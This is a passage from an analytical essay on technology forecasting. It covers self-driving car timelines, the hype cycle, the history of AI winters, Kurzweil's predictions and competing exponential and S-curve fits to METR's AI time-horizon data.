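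Brooks was also too optimistic in places. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 but now thinks this is very unlikely.

Repeated surveys also measure slippage, because similar people answer similar questions each time. McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021 and 2023 and found that their expected launch dates had slipped by two to three years on average, so the expected launch was no closer than it had been two years earlier. Litman's dates are much later, but they have slipped too. According to Lavasani's dissertation, Litman predicted in his 2014 edition that autonomous cars would make up 80 to 100 per cent of sales in the 2050s, and in the 2026 edition he moved this to the 2060s.

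Repeated delays don't show that a technology will never arrive. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. That was true of Cruise's robotaxis, but Waymo kept operating and had many times more riders within two years. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead* (2025) concluded that past predictions had tended to be too optimistic, and it expects large robotaxi fleets to remain limited to select cities for the next decade. Forecasters who have been too optimistic for years may overcorrect and become too pessimistic, as some did in the opposite direction with electric cars.

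### The hype cycle

The hype cycle, a curve from the research company Gartner, seems to explain this history. It plots expectations for a technology over time. Expectations rise to a peak after an early breakthrough, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover slowly to a plateau as the technology becomes useful to many buyers. Each year Gartner places new technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

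In 2015 Gartner put autonomous vehicles at the peak of its Hype Cycle and estimated that they would reach the plateau in five to ten years, or by 2025 at the latest. By 2018 it had split them into Level 4 and Level 5 and put both more than ten years away. The order of events fits the cycle fairly well, since enthusiasm gave way to disappointment and Waymo's expansion followed. But Gartner's dates were wrong, as the carmakers' were. Splitting the category was sensible, though it makes the original placement harder to evaluate.

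The investor Michael Mullany examined Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. He found that only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, were identified early by Gartner and then moved through the cycle even somewhat predictably. Many others disappeared, and some important technologies never appeared on the charts before they succeeded. His judgements of which technologies succeeded are partly subjective. Still, a forecaster can't assume that a technology in the trough will recover, because many never do.

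### From hand-built modules to end-to-end learning

Self-driving cars also went through what engineers might call a paradigm shift. The usual design in the 2010s had separate modules for identifying objects, predicting their movements and planning a route around them, with many hand-written rules. In end-to-end learning, a single neural network instead learns from examples to turn camera images into driving decisions. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with such a network in early 2024.

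Some people foresaw the change. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had trained a small neural network to steer a van in the late 1980s, and the British company Wayve committed to end-to-end learning when it was founded in 2017. They had a technical reason to expect the change, since engineers can't write a rule for every rare event. In Kuhn's terms, the modular systems had a serious anomaly and a challenger. But the challenger had been available for almost 30 years, so forecasters couldn't use its existence to predict when the change would happen.

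The adoption forecasts did not depend on a switch from modular systems to end-to-end learning. Arbib and Seba explicitly assumed only existing technology, and Litman and Lavasani worked from the histories of other products. The switch hasn't clearly affected launch dates either. Waymo opened its Phoenix service with a largely modular system more than three years before Tesla switched, and Tesla still needed human supervisors afterward. End-to-end learning may matter more for the speed of expansion, if a network trained to drive in one city needs less new work in the next. A fair test would compare how long companies using each approach take to expand from their first driverless city to their tenth.

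## Earlier waves of artificial intelligence

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have worked in two main ways. In symbolic AI, programmers give a computer explicit rules for handling symbols that stand for things in the world. Neural networks, which are made of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, learn from examples. Each approach has gone in and out of favour. When researchers trained a neural network to steer a van in the late 1980s, most of their field had abandoned the approach twenty years earlier. Researchers call the slumps in funding and interest "AI winters". Forecasters can test the paradigm-shift and S-curve frameworks on this history because people at the time published dated forecasts as well as warnings.

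### The perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed the perceptron, a neural network that could learn to sort simple patterns into classes. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, a unit switches on when:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Training changes the weights whenever the machine gives a wrong answer. But a single layer of such units cannot learn some tasks. Suppose a unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It must stay off when both are 0, so the threshold θ can't be negative. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed θ. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. A second layer solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train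 one.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traced what happened next, partly through interviews with more than 40 people. By the mid-1960s the limits of single-layer machines were becoming obvious and the field was in crisis. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University turned to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to symbolic AI and began a robotics project. Rosenblatt kept looking for a solution. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two symbolic AI researchers at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the machines' limits. Most AI researchers concluded that neural networks weren't worth pursuing.

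Up to this point, the history fits Kuhn's cycle well. Neural networks had a serious anomaly, many of their supporters lost confidence, and a rival approach took over within about five years. Someone who used the cycle in 1965 to predict that symbolic AI would soon dominate would have been right.

But neural networks came back in the 1980s. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield designed one based on an analogy with statistical physics, and by 1985 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had developed the idea into a multilayer network that could learn. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on back-propagation, which trains a layered network by tracing errors in its output back to the weights that caused them. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s but met considerable resistance. In 1988 Minsky and Papert argued that many of their 1969 conclusions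 still held, but they had much less influence this time.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the 1969 proofs did not settle the controversy over neural networks by themselves. The proofs mainly concerned single layers, and Rosenblatt's group insisted that more complex machines were promising. Olazaran attributes the official view, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own system for allocating resources and authority. Many scientists would reject his assumption that technical superiority never ends a scientific controversy on its own. They could still accept his narrower point about the proofs, since a proof about one layer doesn't establish that two layers will fail.

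Kuhn's theory can explain part of this, because he said scientists could set a problem aside until somebody had better tools. But he also thought that revolutions end in total victory, and here the losing side returned after about twenty years. In 1991, Olazaran expected the two approaches to coexist for at least a while. When experts call an approach finished, a forecaster should ask whether they have shown that it can't work or only that it doesn't work yet.

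### Forecasts from the first boom

The early successes of symbolic AI inspired some very optimistic forecasts. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original statements. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

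Researchers were less uniformly optimistic than the period's reputation suggests. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he added that people would keep an advantage in several kinds of job. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27 per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent chose more than 50. Few people would have said that computers had reached this level by 2022, when the 50 years ended, so the answer of more than 50 years was the most accurate.

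There were public warning signs. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that machines could not translate general scientific text and had no immediate prospect of doing so, and the government cancelled its funding for the work. After James Lighthill's critical report of 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus was badly wrong to suggest that computers might be near the limit of their abilities.

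Historians still disagree about whether the mid-1970s were a slump. Some date the first AI winter to about 1973, while Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Given this disagreement decades later, a forecaster at the time could hardly have used a crisis in the field to set a date for a transition.

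### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

By the early 1980s many researchers had turned from general intelligence to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow job. One, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

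Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The plan had a deadline, but people could disagree about what would count as intelligent. The United States set up a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without producing computers that most people would call intelligent.

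Muehlhauser thinks expectations in this boom were mainly about useful, narrow programs. Between 1971 and 1992 he finds only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and none relied on the success of expert systems.

Whether expert systems seemed to be levelling off depended on which S-curve people looked at. Adoption was rising steeply, but some experts doubted that performance was improving much. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, thought the programs used twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computing was cheaper. At a panel discussion that year, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of what might follow if expectations ran too high. The market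 did slump around the end of the decade, but a company that stopped investing in 1984 would have missed several good years. Later in the decade, the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems and saving an estimated $10 million a year.

### Deep learning in 2012

Neural networks had their most famous success in October 2012, when Hinton's group entered AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The contest used ImageNet, a database of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a computer vision researcher who recalled that three rival entries had error rates between 27 and 28 per cent, while the neural network's was 17 per cent. The result stunned specialists who had spent years refining their own methods.

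The ideas behind the winning network were old, and back-propagation had been widely known for 26 years. Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, was at the conference. According to the same researcher, somebody asked him whether the new models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented then, and he said they were exactly the same. The main differences were that researchers now had far more labelled images and much faster chips.

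Three similar error rates from a single contest can't show that progress with the older methods was levelling off, though it may look that way in hindsight. The researcher remembered the field as excited about ImageNet, with no sign of a crisis.

Cardon and colleagues compared the influence of about 106,000 publications on neural networks with that of about 66,000 on symbolic methods, and found that neural networks became the more influential in the mid-1990s. A forecaster who took this as the start of a revolution would have waited more than 15 years for the breakthrough in computer vision. The result also depends on the search terms used to collect the publications.

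None of the forecasts that Muehlhauser discusses used the state of symbolic AI or computer vision to predict when neural networks would take over. Some people foresaw the direction of the change. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which groups of components share each function, which is a good description of a neural network. In 2001 Kurzweil expected neural-network calculations to dominate computing eventually. Neither gave a date. In 1963 Shannon wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right that it would take time, but it took more than twice as long as he expected.

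To predict when neural networks would beat the older methods, a forecaster would have needed to know how much data and computing power they required to do so, which nobody knew until somebody tried it.

### Kurzweil's two kinds of forecast

Kurzweil went further than most in using paradigms to predict timing. He stacked the S-curves of successive paradigms and held that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. His own history of computing does not fit that rule. He dated the transistor to about 1947 and the integrated circuit to about 1958, 11 years later, but expected the integrated-circuit paradigm to last about 60 years.

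He forecast computing power from the growth formula described earlier. His dates for human-like abilities also depend on software, since he called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a human brain and copy its design, and he expected that robots the size of blood cells could do the scanning by 2030. The table scores some of his main forecasts.

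| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2010 | Reached in 2012, at peak speed |
| Finer lithography has run its course | 2019 | Chipmakers began volume production with extreme ultraviolet light |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2023 | Roughly 400 times too high |
| Computers read and understand documents on their own | 2010s | Roughly right |
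| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |

The supercomputer was IBM's Sequoia. For the 2023 forecast, a fair comparison is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at 32-bit precision, or about 5 × 10^13 per thousand dollars. Neural networks can use less precise calculations, which the card performs much faster. Measured by those calculations, the forecast was 25 to 50 times too high. A personal blog post, *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), found a shortfall of about 1,000 times for a similar forecast, but it used an Apple desktop computer, which is an expensive way to buy computing power.

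Kurzweil wrote that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates by relatively few years. This is true only if growth stays very fast. Closing a 400-fold gap takes almost nine years if computing per dollar doubles every year, as he believed in 2001, but about 17 years if it doubles every two.

His forecast about reading was much better. Language models could do a good deal of what he described by about 2020, although they learned from text and not from a scanned brain. He had mentioned training neural networks to understand language as another possible route, so he deserves some credit for the method too. He has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human in conversation. If one does, that won't make his hardware forecast any more accurate.

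His wider record is mixed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Nine volunteers later assessed 172 statements about 2009, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Another 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 24 per cent were rated true or weakly true and 67 per cent false or weakly false, and that his predictions about virtual reality did particularly badly. These percentages depend on how the scorers divide up his predictions, many of which have loopholes, according to IEEE Spectrum.

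### Modis and the choice of milestones

Modis, in *The Singularity Myth*, criticised Kurzweil for using imprecise definitions, checking data carelessly and failing to estimate uncertainties. These problems are especially serious for Kurzweil's charts of historical milestones, which run from the origin of life to the computer and show ever shorter gaps between events. Without a clear definition of a milestone, an author can choose events that fit the trend.

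Kurzweil had already answered the charge that he chose events selectively in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found acceleration in all of them, so he probably didn't create the pattern by picking events himself. But people generally know recent history in more detail and divide it into more events, so every list could share the same bias. The lists also weren't fully independent, since they included work by Modis.

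Modis and Kurzweil disagreed about the pace of technological change, in large part because they fitted different curves to similar data. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis combined milestones from thirteen sources, including himself, and used a logistic curve to estimate that technological change had peaked around 1990. Kurzweil saw accelerating growth and expected a "singularity", a period of change too fast for people to follow, around the middle of this century.

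Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, adds that growth begins to look explosive by the time it reaches about 13 per cent of its ceiling. He estimates that only about tenfold growth remains after this "knee", which seems to imply an early slowdown. But a forecaster still has to know when the knee occurs. Judging from Kurzweil's formula for 2001 and the graphics card above, computing per dollar has grown roughly 10,000-fold since that year, so either computing had not reached its knee by then or the tenfold limit is wrong.

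### The record of dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. They also tested the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found that only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

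Their best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts look the same as everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and Brooks, for example, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, another version of the same post, gives Armstrong's new figures:

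| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Fifteen of the 95 dated predictions had failed by 2012. They look much like the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala took this similarity as a sign that newer forecasts may share the same biases. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because only forecasts with early dates could have failed by then, and the other 80 were still open.

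Muehlhauser examined a related collection of 65 forecasts and found that it was not very diverse. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19, although Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29. The organisation that assembled the collection had ties to the same futurists, and a search among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

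Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more useful for judging the two frameworks. Grind is progress through steady work and money, which people can often predict fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and its timing is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem posed in 1859. They took its age as some evidence that a proof was not close, but thought that any forecast of the date would need a much wider range than a forecast of grind. Forecasters who extend a trend in computing treat AI as grind, so they must also show that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

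AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* judges AI forecasts less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially informative. It finds that they tend to give dates that are too early, partly because optimists are more likely to become experts in the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Levermore (2023), however, scored a 2016 survey of AI experts and judged that progress had been slower than the experts had expected in game playing and robotics, but faster in text generation and coding. Moving every date later to correct for optimism would have made the forecasts for text generation and coding less accurate.

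## Forecasts that AI progress will level off or keep its pace

AI forecasters now often extend a measured trend instead of asking experts for a date. The most widely used measurement is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR introduced in 2025. Some have fitted an exponential curve to it and expect AI to do months of human work within a few years. Others have fitted an S-curve to much the same data and concluded that progress may already be slowing.

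### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR gave 28 AI models 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The tasks ranged from small steps in everyday programming to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. Skilled people attempted the same tasks, and METR defined each task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. Where it had no usable human times, it used an estimate.

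For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for the chance p that it succeeds at a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour one.

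The second step was to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, d, and draw a straight line:

ln h = a + bd

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2/b. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The line explained 98 per cent of the variation and, extended forward, reached a month of human work (167 working hours) in 2030.

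In a note for METR in January 2026, Kwa warned against reading too much into individual horizon figures. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person five hours, so people can't hand over any such task and rely on the result. The model also usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't measure how long it works alone. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. Horizons also vary by kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. Kwa still stood by the slope of the trend, because a twofold error in one model's horizon matters little when horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude.

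### The plateau of 2024

Progress on METR's measure did not slow, although news reports in late 2024 described a plateau in the gains from training ever larger models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with 210 days over the longer period. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, which seemed to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering.

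The reports may have been right about larger models and still have misled forecasters about AI as a whole, because a second method took over, as in a series of stacked S-curves. But the new method did not bring the sudden leap that some people expected either. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but horizons did not get that long. He judged that progress that year was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

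### An S-curve with its midpoint in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve but reported a midpoint far in the future.

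Newer data may explain part of the difference, and so may the way each group measured errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared gap between the curve and the horizon in raw time, while METR fits its trend to logarithms. In an invented example, a curve gives 8 minutes for an early model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 176 minutes for a recent one whose horizon is 160. The recent model's error is larger in raw time, at 16 minutes against 4, but the early model's is larger in logarithms because the curve gives double its actual horizon.

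| | Early model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 4 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Fitted horizon | 8 minutes | 176 minutes |
| Squared error in raw minutes | 16 | 256 |
| Squared error in logarithms | 0.48 | 0.009 |

In raw minutes, the recent model's error counts 16 times as much as the early model's, although the curve is only 10 per cent too high for the recent model. The early model's error counts about 50 times as much in logarithms, because the curve is wrong by a factor of two for that model. A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models. Any curve that stays near zero until 2023 will have small errors in minutes on the older ones, whatever growth rate it implies for them.

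A logarithmic scale suits these data better. Kwa described the usual uncertainty in a horizon as a factor of about two in each direction, so a horizon of several hours has a much larger error in minutes than one of a few seconds. Squared error in raw time treats a 20-minute miss as equally serious for both, so it gives the most weight to the models whose horizons METR knows least precisely in minutes. A midpoint fitted to such data also tends to fall near the present anyway.

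The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The units appear to be minutes, which would make the typical misses about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable, because the curves were fitted to minimise different kinds of error and the comparison uses the kind their own curve minimises. Their curve also has three adjustable constants, compared with two for METR's, and they scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

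### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also built a model with a cause behind the slowdown. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂R)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes from data, size and ordinary training. R is the ability added by training it to reason, and is zero for models without such training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two abilities multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can keep overall ability rising after the base model has levelled off. The researchers proved that the product of several equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints keeps growing until the last midpoint and then flattens.

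Fitted to METR's data, this model put the midpoints at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues noted that another breakthrough as large as reasoning would change the forecast, and left others to judge whether one was likely.

They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that a reasonable-looking change of method can move the midpoint from the distant future to the recent past, which makes their own midpoint fragile too. They went beyond their stated aim when they wrote that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods.

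### What later models did

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the simple S-curve, whose midpoint was June 2025, could never rise above twice its level at that date. Kwa's and Greenblatt's figures suggest that leading models then had horizons of roughly an hour to an hour and a half, which implies a ceiling of two to three hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the fitted data. Even the lower end of the 95 per cent interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, was well above the likely ceiling.

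This result couldn't refute the two-part model, because the model still agreed with METR's exponential at that point. A better test came on 20 November 2026, when METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. There was no sign of the levelling off that the two-part model had projected from July.

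METR's original exponential was also too low. Cotra calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. She allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A month before the end of the year, the horizon was already about 40 hours, or one working week, which was near the top of her range. The comparison with earlier figures is inexact because METR had added longer tasks in the meantime.

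| Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | about 6 months | Greenblatt |
| First part of 2025 | about 4.5 months | Greenblatt |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | METR, reported by Faisal |

So horizons kept growing exponentially, but the rate increased. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, three times the original pace. A horizon of 40 hours would grow to a month of work in about seven months at the faster rate and about fourteen at the slower one. A forecaster who took the 98 per cent fit in 2025 as evidence of a fixed rate would have dated that milestone years too late. The pattern is also evidence against the simplest version of the staggered S-curves, in which growth slows each time a component passes its midpoint.

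Most other forecasts from this period also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027, also overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

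### The Lindy argument

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will flatten at the moment somebody analyses it. His examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed the decline in birth rates slowing, while the real rates kept falling. He argues that anyone who expects AI to level off soon should either model the causes of progress or explain why a simple default doesn't apply.

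By default he uses Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown duration will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates AI's rapid progress from 2019, so it has lasted seven years, and he puts the chance that it ends within the next two at 22 per cent.

The figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The trend will end within two years only if it lasts less than nine years in total, and in that case more than seven-ninths of it has already passed. The chance of arriving that late at random is two-ninths, or 22 per cent. In general, for a trend that has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within x more is:

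P = x / (a + x)

The median remaining time is then a, or seven years here. (Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite.)

The answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would lower the chance to 18 per cent. But his rule is based on the time since a trend last changed shape, and growth in METR's horizons sped up around 2024. Counting from then gives a trend only two years old and a 50 per cent chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so a forecaster can't treat the whole 50 per cent as the chance of a plateau.

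The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which long-lived trends are fairly common, and admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. His 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years corresponds to an exponent of 1, but one trend isn't enough to determine the exponent. With an exponent of 2, long-lived trends are rarer and the chance rises to 1 − (7/9)², or 40 per cent.

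People also pay more attention to a trend once its growth has become conspicuous or expensive, so they don't look at it at a random moment and may be seeing it late in its life. Forecasters know something about the inputs, too. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, leaving aside any help that AI gives to research. Alexander offers his rule only to people who distrust such models, and it is a useful default for them because it makes a confident forecast of an immediate plateau hard to defend without further evidence. But his 22 per cent is still a substantial chance, and a forecaster who simply extends the line ignores it.

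### From human time to difficulty

Anyone who extends the trend upward must also assume that a task's length for humans remains a good guide to its difficulty for AI, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the first with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They let the line bend, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, so a model could move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted success better on tasks held back from the fit.

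Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. This suggests that METR's chart tracks a real improvement, even where the conversion into minutes is unreliable. But they saw no reason why the relationship between ability and human time should stay roughly straight for longer tasks. If the line is flat again between a week and a month, models could cross that range quickly without becoming much more capable. If it is steep, a long run of doublings could end even while ability kept improving at the same rate.

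The longest tasks are also the least well measured. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested bias is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The doubling time could then be wrong as well.

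### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam tested the second assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI, using the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. He estimated the newest models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data for the same models and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long by the same standard.

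He also estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. His ratios imply that the corresponding figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Much of this gap comes from requiring 80 per cent success. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. The internal horizon at 50 per cent success was therefore probably a few hours instead of a few minutes. On real work, the agents' success rate seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, but they often fail even at short tasks.

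One possible reason, raised in a reply to Naam's article, is that some of the tasks are impossible as written. If 15 per cent of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Other critics told Naam that the Epoch index might be a poor basis for estimating horizons, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, might be far ahead of both companies. These points could shrink the ratios considerably, but only a very large error would remove a 33-fold gap.

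A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If this continues, the error in dates taken from METR's trend will grow each year for ordinary research work. However, four months at one company is too short to establish a growth rate, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had doubled since March.

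### Work that needs judgement

METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and such tasks are the easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct results. This works well for code and mathematics but poorly when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found might not extend to work that is hard to check.

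METR's November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

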